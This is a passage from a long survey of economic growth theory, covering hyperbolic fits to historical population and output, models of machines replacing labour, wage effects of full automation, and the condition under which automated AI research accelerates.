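The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australia's people were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the probability of four regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

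This is the better of the two tests because it doesn't depend on estimates of ancient growth rates. But it has only five cases, and a larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The model also fits the quantities less well than the ranking. It predicts about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density, and it needs a feedback from population to growth about six times as strong as the one in the world population data. Kremer acknowledged both problems and suggested that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality might explain part of them.

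### How the loop broke

Kremer's fuller model explains why von Foerster's prediction failed. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. As incomes rise, families at first raise more children, but eventually they have fewer, partly because an adult's time becomes more valuable and partly because parents spend more on education. Economists call this fall in death rates and then birth rates the demographic transition. After it, new ideas still raise incomes but no longer increase the population.

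In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this break to explain why growth in world output accelerated over ten thousand years while income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the last 150 years. Labour, capital and technology were once all "accumulable", meaning that a society could increase each by reinvesting its output, but labour then stopped being accumulable.

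Machines that do people's work would make the supply of workers depend on output again. A firm would build another machine whenever its work was worth more than its cost, much as a Malthusian population grew whenever income exceeded subsistence. A new worker would take as long to produce as a machine does, instead of about twenty years, and falling birth rates would no longer matter much. The comparison with Malthus holds only if machines can replace people in nearly everything, including finding ideas.

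### Roodman's fit to world output

Roodman applied the hyperbola to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, because he thought output a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population. His series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. (Both figures are in 1990 dollars.)

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a method borrowed from option pricing, in which random shocks arrive at every moment and feed into later growth. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such data and treated departures from it as errors, which ignores the way one shock affects everything after it. If a plague delays an invention by a century, it also delays whatever the invention would have led to. Roodman estimated the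 exponent ε at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of output raised the growth rate by nearly half.

Starting from 2019, Roodman's fitted model put the median date of an explosion to infinity at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the model's equation is correct, the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion merely possible. When he started the same model in 10,000 BC, the median explosion came in 1527, and in some simulated histories it came thousands of years earlier or later.

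He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and comparing its forecasts with the next observation. World output was higher than in 95% of the simulations in 1820, and above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. This clustering suggests that growth in the nineteenth century broke with what came before, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than hyperbolic growth would be.

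By the blow-up formula, an exponent of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 imply that output was growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. But output had doubled over the previous 19 years, which is less than 4% a year. Keeping the same exponent but starting from the actual growth rate puts the singularity roughly in the late 2060s.

Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests, but he did not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth could use up to his model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He argued that steady growth is the harder pattern to explain. Standard models produce it only when the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. Population is the most natural candidate, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing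 at about the same pace.

Davidson's report grew partly out of work on Roodman's model. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post, notes that the model implies a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, but attributes the past acceleration to output producing more people. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI restores that link. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gave a 30% probability to explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. His employer, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted the analysis because his colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2100 at about 80%. She defined this as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, so her estimate is hard to reconcile with Davidson's.

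### Hanson's eras

Hanson (2000) models world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate, rather than as the single curve Roodman fitted. All the exponentials are present from the start, but the faster ones begin so small that they take a very long time to make a noticeable difference to the total. In a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Hanson put the doubling time of the human economy at about a quarter of a million years under hunting, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry.

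A sum of steady exponentials can look like a single accelerating curve for a long time. If farming output doubles every 900 years, and industry starts as a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15, total growth begins at 0.08% a year. It reaches 2.2% after 150 years and 4.5% after 225, then levels off at 4.6% because industry has become nearly the whole economy. Someone who fitted a hyperbola to the first two centuries would wrongly forecast that growth would keep accelerating.

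The two approaches therefore give different forecasts, as AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out. A continuous hyperbola implies that growth should be speeding up now. Hanson's eras imply steady growth until a new era begins, and then a much larger change. Farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of nearly 280, and industry shortened it by a factor of 60. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Even doubling every three months means growth of about 1,500% a year, far beyond the threshold for explosive growth.

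Two earlier jumps are a very small sample for estimating the size or date of a third. Hanson's equation also does not explain what starts a new era, though he has suggested that machine intelligence could start one. Assuming separate eras is not necessarily more cautious than assuming a single accelerating curve. Roodman noted that if each new era arrived sooner than the last and grew faster, the sequence itself would end in a singularity.

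### Kurzweil's trend in computing

The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil forecast the singularity for 2045 without using a model of population or output. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" and his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that technologies build on one another, so progress is exponential and the exponential rate itself tends to rise. His main evidence was the amount of computing that a dollar buys, which had grown enormously over a century as relays replaced electromechanical calculators and were followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and chips.

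Roodman's median of 2047 is close to Kurzweil's date, but the agreement means little because they extrapolated different things. Kurzweil's trend is in the price of one input, so it is open to Hanson's objection to Vinge that decades of faster computers had not done much for growth.

Kurzweil also pointed to the shrinking gaps between major events in the history of life and technology. Roodman traces this kind of argument to the French writer François Meyer, who in 1947 marked upswings in human development at 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Each gap is about two-fifths as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the gaps would shrink to nothing around 2180. But the result depends entirely on which events Meyer chose, and people tend to remember the recent past in more detail, which shortens the later gaps.

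### How much of the past is guesswork

The most thorough criticism of the long-run evidence came from Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thought a single transition explained that at least as well as hyperbolic growth over many thousands of years.

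Specialists share his low opinion of the data. Guinnane (2023), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, describes many of McEvedy and Jones's estimates as little more than guesses. He adds that they often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, which makes the figures a poor test of any theory about economies. According to *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

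Errors of that size are enough to remove the acceleration in ancient population growth. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth then averages 0.037% a year up to the year 1 and 0.061% afterwards, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for the year 1 is 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead slows from 0.042% to 0.034%.

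Other data sets add little independent evidence, because most of them have the same origin. DeLong (1998) built his series for world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used DeLong's series. Angus Maddison, whose income estimates are standard, also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Since nearly everyone before 1800 lived close to subsistence, early output figures are mostly population figures multiplied by a constant.

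It is less clear that the guesses bias the data towards hyperbolic growth. Kremer pointed out that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps by assuming constant exponential growth, this would have counted against his model.

Garfinkel also questioned the model. He thought it exaggerated the role of innovation in ancient growth, and he found that recent data on one of its parameters could make the acceleration disappear. Growth in the model accelerates only if λ > θβ, which means that the returns to research, λ/β, must exceed land's share of income, θ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/β in the modern American economy. At that value, the model just fails to accelerate if land's share is one third, but accelerates easily if it is one tenth. Neither number is known well enough for the ancient world to settle which case applies, and modern research may be a poor guide to how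 ancient farmers improved their tools.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments. He accepted that the population data between the year 1 and 1500 were too noisy to use, but he thought removing them didn't much weaken the case for continuous acceleration, since that period had also been one of the main pieces of evidence against it. He gave more weight to the better-documented period after 1500. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.25% a year from 1500 to 1800, 0.6% in the nineteenth century and 1% from 1900 to 1960. Christiano argued that three steady exponentials fit this growth badly, even though they have more adjustable parameters.

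That is a good objection to sharp breaks between eras, but a weaker one to a single transition spread over several centuries, since growth would also rise gradually during such a transition. Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was a messy series of eras, each with a rough upper limit on growth.

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether ε equals 1, although any ε above 0 leads to a singularity. He also defended Kremer's statistics, because Kremer had checked whether his errors were independent of one another, while most of Kremer's critics had no explicit model of error. But Roodman conceded that his own results had already suggested that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past.

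Later writers have not settled the dispute. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, had already extended the single-break view, arguing that the singularity was the long nineteenth century and that people may never again see such profound change happen so fast. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek rely only on the undisputed fact that growth accelerated with the industrial revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot do so again.

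The evidence that growth has followed a hyperbola since the first farmers is weak, and it can't support a date such as 2047. The case for faster growth in future depends on this evidence less than the long debate about it suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could accelerate if machines replace workers, and they find this argument persuasive even if the theory is wrong about ancient history.

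## Capital that replaces labour

Machines that can replace workers would let an economy enlarge its workforce by investing, and growth would speed up even if none of the machines did research. In the simplest case, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, and the pace of growth depends on how many machines each machine can build in a year. If each builds one, their number doubles every year. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth accelerates if the machines also get better at building, since they might double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

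### Simon's equation

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that computers would "in our time" be able to do anything a person could, but he did not expect productivity to rise much faster. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books* (Simon 1966), he forecast an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which is growth of about 3.5% a year.

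The Yale economist William Nordhaus thinks these two predictions conflict. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, traces Simon's reasoning to an equation for the cost of one unit of goods:

1 = w × a_L + r × a_K

Here w is the wage, r is the return on capital, and a_L and a_K are the amounts of labour and capital needed to produce one unit of output. Each unit sells for 1, and competition keeps its cost equal to its price. Suppose a unit takes 0.7 hours of labour at a wage of 1, and 3 units of capital at a return of 10%, so that labour costs 0.7 and capital 0.3. If an invention halves the capital required, the cost falls to 0.85. Firms then compete for workers and capital, which raises wages or the return on capital until the cost is back at 1. Simon assumed that savers would supply as much capital as firms wanted at about the same return, so labour gets the whole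 gain and the wage rises to 1.21.

New technology can't lower both wages and the return on capital, at least under Simon's assumptions, and this part of the argument has lasted. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts how later economists, unaware that Simon had published the key result, showed that technology should raise average wages if capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods.

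Nordhaus attributes the mistake to Simon's further assumption that capital's share of income would stay roughly constant. A machine that can do anything a person can would change that share. Suppose that 5 units of capital can now produce one unit of goods a year without labour. Capital then earns 20% a year, and extra saving doesn't lower the return, because the new machines don't need workers. Firms that still use the old method must also pay 20% for their capital. This comes to 0.6 per unit of goods, which leaves 0.4 for 0.7 hours of work, so the wage falls from 1 to 0.57. Simon's equation still holds, but the gain has gone to the owners of capital, who can reinvest it in more machines.

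### What it would take to grow fast

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what any technology would have to do to make the economy grow very fast. He treated growth as the outcome of a market in which investors supply capital and projects compete for it. Capital here includes skills as well as equipment. With a standard assumption about people's aversion to risk, his equations give

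growth of total output = s × (p − n) / (i − s)

where s is the fraction of capital that people use to make more capital, p is the rate at which they discount the future, n is population growth, and i is the part of an investment's benefit that the investor keeps. Hanson set p at 3%, n at 1.4% and, somewhat arbitrarily, i at 50%. Output then grows 3.4% a year if s is 34%, his estimate for 1995. At 45% it grows 14%, and at 49% it grows 78%.

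The economy therefore has a slow mode and a fast mode. While s is well below i, better technology mostly leads people to invest more, and the return stays close to what impatient savers demand. As s approaches i, investment can hardly rise, so better technology raises both the return and the growth rate.

Hanson estimated that the ratio of s to i had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995. If the trend continued, it would reach 100% around 2150. This forecast is weak because he calculated the ratio from growth rates rather than observing it, and he called the 1750 figure very crude. With world output now growing about 3.1% a year and population about 1%, the same calculation gives 61%, so the economy has since moved away from the fast mode.

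Hanson's argument about single inventions is more useful. Few investors hold a long-term right to a project such as colonising the Moon, so they race to be first. They start as soon as the project promises an ordinary return, and so lose the larger return it would have earned if everyone had waited. A technology that improves only the best projects may therefore leave growth unchanged. To produce very fast growth, a technology would have to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still funds, which means improving almost every form of capital. Hanson found it hard to see how one technology could do that. A machine that can replace any worker is perhaps the best candidate, since nearly every project uses labour.

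### Hanson's model of machine workers

Hanson turned to that case within months. On 30 September 1998, ten days after the debate on Vinge's thesis ended, he told the Extropians list that he had "finally" done a formal analysis. In the full paper, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

where M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour, L, is the sum of human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, while the intelligent machines compete with them.

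At first the intelligent machines cost more than the workers they would replace, so nobody builds any. Growth in this phase is

(growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × q) / (1 − β − γ)

where q is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. General technology improves 1% a year, population grows 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes q about 35%. Output grows 4.3% a year.

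Once machines are cheap enough to do workers' jobs, α moves from the population term to the computer term:

(growth of A + (α + γ) × q) / (1 − β − α − γ)

When capital replaces labour, growth rises to 45% a year and output doubles every 18 months. The numerator of the growth-rate fraction is five times as large, because the input that performs the work becomes 35% cheaper each year, whereas it used to grow by 1.5%. The denominator is half as large, because firms can now buy that input with the previous year's output.

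This is explosive growth, but it does not accelerate once the transition is over. Hanson chose exponents that add up to less than 1, so that doubling every input less than doubles output, and he fixed the rates at which technology improves. He also tried letting technology improve with production experience. Moving 0.9% of output from human labour to computers then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 1% eliminated steady growth. A result this sensitive to small changes is not much use as a forecast, and Hanson kept to the fixed rates.

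The transition need not be sudden. In a second version, jobs differ in how large an advantage people have over computers, and computers take over the easiest ones first. If that advantage is three times as large in a fairly hard job as in a fairly easy one, the share of jobs done by computers could rise from a quarter to three-quarters in four years. That assumes computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year.

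Machines may not have to get cheaper to replace human labour. Trammell and Korinek observe that if it is possible at any cost to build a machine that can do all work, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. In their model, with a capital share of one third, that happens when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a machine that replaces one worker. Suppose the machine's cost stays at $1 million, without any improvement in the machine, and each worker has $200,000 of capital. If capital per worker grows 2% a year, it passes $500,000 after about 46 years, and firms begin to build the machines.

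### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus wanted the simplest model in which information technology could produce accelerating growth. Output comes from labour, L, and information capital, K, with a technology term A that makes each unit of capital more productive:

Y = F(A × K, L)

People invest a constant fraction, s, of output, so dK/dt = sY. A improves at a constant rate, h. Everything that isn't information capital counts as labour. If κ (kappa) is the share of income that goes to capital, the growth rate of output is

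κ × (h + sY/K) + (1 − κ) × growth of L

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour decides what happens to κ. If it is below 1, κ shrinks towards zero as capital becomes plentiful, and growth falls to the growth rate of labour, however fast computers improve. If it equals 1, κ is constant and growth settles at a steady rate. With κ at one third, h at 10% and a constant workforce, that rate is 5% a year. If the elasticity is above 1, κ rises towards 1, labour stops mattering, and output becomes proportional to A × K. The ratio of output to capital then rises in line with A, and the growth rate approaches

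h + (sY/K at the start) × e^(ht)

Suppose that capital already receives nearly all income, h is 10%, and investment at first adds 5% a year to the capital stock. Output then grows 15% a year. The contribution from investment rises in proportion to e^(ht), which doubles about every seven years, so output growth reaches 20% a year after seven years, 30% after fourteen and 50% after twenty-one. After seventy years it is about 5,500% a year.

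This is a Type I growth explosion, in which output never becomes infinite at a finite date. Technology improves by 10% a year however large the economy becomes, and the part of growth that comes from building machines always takes seven years to double. A finite-time singularity would require technology to improve faster as output rises, and Nordhaus left this feedback out.

He found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to check it. He assumed a constant workforce, technology improving 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 200% a year after about 70 years. It takes that long because the elasticity is only slightly above 1. For capital's share to rise from 20% to 80% at that elasticity, effective capital per worker (A × K / L) must grow about a millionfold. With an elasticity of 2, it would need to grow only 256-fold.

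Wages rise even as labour's share of income falls toward zero, because output grows much faster than that share shrinks. In this type of production function, wage growth equals the growth rate of output per worker divided by the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow 80% as fast as output per worker, and by year 80 of the simulation they are growing 200% a year.

That result treats all workers alike. Nordhaus also considered an economy in which computers can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. Skilled wages rise steeply, while unskilled wages fall along with the price of computers. He compared unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could quickly add long columns of figures and were in high demand until calculating machines arrived.

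### When spending shifts towards fast-improving goods

Nordhaus also showed how changes in consumer spending could speed up growth without any change in how firms combine workers and machines. Suppose people buy only information, whose producers become 10% more productive each year, and handicrafts, whose producers never become more productive. Total consumption then grows at the average of 10% and zero, weighted by the share of spending on each good. If the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is above 1, people spend a larger share of their income on information as it gets cheaper, and the average moves towards 10%.

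Nordhaus calls this a demand-side singularity, but it is much milder than the supply-side version. Growth only approaches the rate of the fastest sector, so in this example it never becomes explosive. The shift in spending is also slow. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts rises 2.5% a year. Computers accounted for about 2% of American consumption in 2000, and at that pace their share would take more than 150 years to reach half.

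Nordhaus compared changes in prices and spending across as many as 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Over the whole period to 2012, if one category's price rose 10% more than another's, spending on it rose about 4% more. That implies an elasticity of roughly 0.56, so spending shifted towards goods that were improving slowly. Pooling the shorter periods gives about 0.8. The estimate for 1990 to 2013 alone is nearly 1.2, which would favour acceleration, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

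Information goods also varied. The price of information equipment fell 21% a year and its share of spending rose, while video equipment became 11% cheaper each year and lost share. In a group of well-measured industries, the net effect of shifts in spending was to reduce consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of gasoline. American consumer spending therefore shows no clear sign of a demand-side singularity, though the most recent decades are less discouraging than the full record.

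### Can past machines tell us about future ones?

Nordhaus's supply-side result requires the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital to be above 1. He also drew six indicators from the model, found that most showed no acceleration in American data, and concluded that the singularity was not near. Commenting on the paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that the best estimates put this elasticity below 1. He did not think this ruled out every model of a singularity, but asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

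There is strong evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is low. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. He adds that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. If capital could already replace workers, each advance in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, also puts the elasticity well below 1, explaining that firms must use workers and machines in roughly fixed proportions whatever their prices.

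However, all these estimates come from machines that do some tasks and leave the rest to people. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, argues that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it. Hanson's machine-intelligence paper gives the example of horses, which carriages made more useful and cars later replaced. An economist who measured the elasticity of substitution between horses and carriages in 1880 would have found that they were complements, but could not have predicted from this that cars would replace horses.

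The change can be abrupt, as in a model that Trammell and Korinek take from Aghion and colleagues. In this model, production requires many tasks, and a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do. The table gives the model's results for an economy with one worker, 10,000 machines and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
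|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 99 | 98 | 99% |
| 99% | 5,050 | 2,550 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 9,921 | 98 | 1% |
| 100% | 10,001 | 1 | 0.01% |

In every row but the last, an economist who added a few machines and observed the change in output would measure an elasticity of 0.5. In the last row, capital and labour are perfect substitutes and the elasticity is infinite, which the economist could not have predicted from the earlier measurements.

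This is a good answer to the objection that the elasticity is too low. The estimates show that accumulating the machines of the past could not make growth accelerate, but they are hardly any evidence about machines that can do everything. The answer also partly meets Hanson's request, because a model in which the elasticity changes at full automation is consistent with the historical data. But the model fits the past only because it predicts nothing unusual about the elasticity until automation is complete, so it is hard to test in advance. The case for accelerating growth then depends on whether engineers can build such machines, which can't be settled with economic data.

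### Data as the missing feedback

Nordhaus assumed that technology improves at a constant rate, and the task model takes the share of automated tasks as given. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) explain both by the data that production generates. For example, a company that runs self-driving cars collects driving data that it can use to improve them. In their model, the productivity of capital in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is all the data the task has ever produced and η lies between 0 and 1. Ten times as much data therefore makes capital less than ten times as productive.

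With a fixed amount of capital, this process can eventually automate every task, but it slows down greatly. If η is 0.2, the share of tasks done by people eventually falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time. If people still did 10% of tasks after ten years, they would do 5% after 160 years. Automation can even stall if tasks are very easy to substitute for one another and differ enough in how well they use data, because capital then crowds into the tasks that already have the most. Data that is useful across tasks prevents this. If data from each task helps automate every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows in the long run.

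The result changes when people can invest in more capital. Consider the late stage, when machines do nearly everything, and ignore wear and tear. Output is D^η × K. Each unit of output adds a unit of data, and a fraction s of it becomes new capital, so in time K is close to s × D. Substituting this into the equation for output gives

dD/dt = s × D^(1+η)

This is the equation for a finite-time singularity, with η as the exponent ε. More capital produces more output and therefore more data, which makes all the capital more productive. A singularity needs both inputs, because data with fixed capital gives ever slower growth, and capital with fixed productivity gives at most steady exponential growth. Farboodi and colleagues call this "explosive growth", but they mean a finite-time singularity. It can still be far off. If η is 0.2 and data initially grows 3% a year, it is 167 years away.

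Unlike Nordhaus, they do not need an elasticity of substitution above 1 between tasks, since automation eventually makes labour and capital substitutes. They do have to assume that more data keeps raising productivity without limit. They base this assumption on experiments in which AI models make fewer errors when trained on more data, and they acknowledge that going from fewer errors to higher economic productivity is a substantial step. If more data stopped helping beyond some level, productivity would stop rising, and growth would settle at a constant exponential rate.

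### Wages under full automation

The models differ more on wages than on growth. In Nordhaus's model, workers become enormously richer because machines never completely replace them. In Hanson's model, machines can replace workers completely, so no employer will pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. Wages therefore fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, and may drop below what a person needs to live. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, the work that people still do generates data that trains the machines that replace them, and wages rise for a time, then stagnate when automation becomes complete.

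In the table above, the wage rises to 2,550 as machines take over 99% of tasks, because the one worker concentrates on the few remaining tasks that limit output. It falls to 1 when machines can do those as well. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found the same rise and fall when they fitted a similar model to economic data. Trammell and Korinek consider the rise robust, but not the fall. Economists can't observe separately how much technology has improved labour and how much it has improved capital, and different divisions that fit the data equally well give different final wages.

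Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once investors have equipped the larger workforce. If their skills differ, total pay for the existing workers rises, although pay falls in some occupations.

Wages can still fall if robots draw investment away from the equipment that people use, as in the example with Simon's equation. One of Trammell and Korinek's models assumes a capital share of one third in the sector that employs people. Wages then keep rising only if that sector's technology improves more than half as fast as the robots. If robots improve 10% a year, the sector's technology must improve more than 5% a year, several times the recent growth rate of American TFP. Scarce land makes falling wages more likely because each additional machine leaves less land for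 people to work with. Trammell (2025) concludes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that economic theory alone cannot determine whether full automation would raise or lower wages.

Some demand for human workers may survive even if machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen to zero, although motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them in most uses. Customers may similarly prefer a human carer, athlete or priest. Hanson calculated that if such jobs kept labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, output would double every 27 months rather than every 18, and wages would again rise with output.

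If wages collapse, people could still grow richer by owning the machines. In Hanson's model, human incomes can rise rapidly if people keep a constant fraction of all capital, but he did not model how they would divide that share among themselves. According to Trammell, about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

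## Research that improves research: when it runs away

Machines can make an economy grow very fast just by replacing workers, but Vinge's singularity requires them to improve the technology used to build later machines. Whether machines that can design better machines would cause an explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before, although I. J. Good thought the explosion was certain.

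Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that does research twice as fast. If each doubling takes the same work, the successor finishes the next one in six months. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the successor also needs a year, and research speed keeps doubling annually. If each takes three times as much, the successor needs 18 months and the machine after it needs 27. In all three cases each machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but only the first case leads to an explosion.

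### From Romer to machines that do research

In Romer's 1990 model, where β is 0, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate of technology. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) showed that data from industrialised countries contradict this. In Jones's model β is positive, so lasting growth requires a growing population. If λ and β are both 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate at first, but the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. The economy ends up with twice the technology it would otherwise have had, growing at the old rate. *Growth* (Jones 1998), a review of such models, notes that population size generally affects either the growth rate or the level of income.

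Growth cannot run away in the 1995 model because better technology does not produce more researchers. Aghion and colleagues changed this in 2017 by letting machines do research. In their milder case, machines gradually take over research tasks while people remain essential for the rest. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year. This has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year, because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks. With λ and β at 1, technology then grows at a steady 2% a year, even if the number of researchers never rises.

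In the more radical case, machines do all the research. Research effort is then the stock of capital, which grows roughly in proportion to technology. If λ is 1, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = A^(2−β)

and has a finite-time singularity whenever β is below 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive β was enough to make growth slow down.

### The condition on r

Recent models apply this to AI by letting A stand for the efficiency of AI software. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the amount of AI labour is then the number of chips multiplied by A. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With hardware fixed and research fully automated, effort is therefore R = k × A, where k is a constant. Putting this into the idea production function gives

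dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (k × A)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software supplies more research effort, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which lowers the growth rate through β. Progress accelerates only if r, the ratio λ/β, exceeds 1.

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, when effort grows steadily. Under full automation, each doubling of efficiency supplies one doubling of effort, so if r is above 1, research produces more than enough new researchers for the next doubling of efficiency.

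Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | r | Tenth doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 4.8 years | 25 years | 164 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

In the last row the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years. In the first row, efficiency keeps rising without limit, but ever more slowly.

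Even with r below 1, automation could produce a great deal of progress. If human researchers have been doubling efficiency every year and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100, then with λ at 1 and β at 1.25, the growth rate jumps a hundredfold and then declines. It returns to its old level only after efficiency has risen 100-million-fold, which takes about 5.7 years. Software may not be able to improve that much, but the example shows that change can be dramatic even below r = 1, the threshold between growth that slows down and growth that speeds up.

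The derivation assumes that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues break this into two links: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the two responses. If a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency raised AI's research ability by only 5%, r would have to exceed 2 for the loop to run away. They also consider the possibility that AI gets much better at improving algorithms but not much better at other work, in which case explosive progress in algorithms would have little effect on output.

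### An example with a date

Li and colleagues illustrate the equation with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are the central estimates in a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. These values make r about 1.39, and λ − β, which is the exponent ε in the blow-up formula, 0.39. Efficiency begins by growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, or 0.154 a month. The blow-up date is therefore

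1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = about 16.7 months

After a year, efficiency has risen 26-fold. After 16 months, it has risen about 4,000-fold and is doubling every five days. Li and colleagues say their figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and Chan's paper treats the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down.

A λ of 1.40 is unusually high, meaning that doubling research effort yields 2.6 times as many ideas. Most versions of the model cap λ at 1 because they assume that researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and there would be no singularity. But changing λ alone may be misleading. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that technology has no natural unit, so data can identify the ratio of the exponents but not each one separately. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39,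 the blow-up instead comes after about 23 months.

Li and colleagues then let discoveries arrive at random, and more often as AI improves. An explosion still happens if r is above 1 and never happens otherwise, but randomness spreads its date over a range. The width of that range depends on the size of a typical discovery.

| Each discovery raises efficiency by | Average date | 90% range | Chance of blow-up within a year |
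|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
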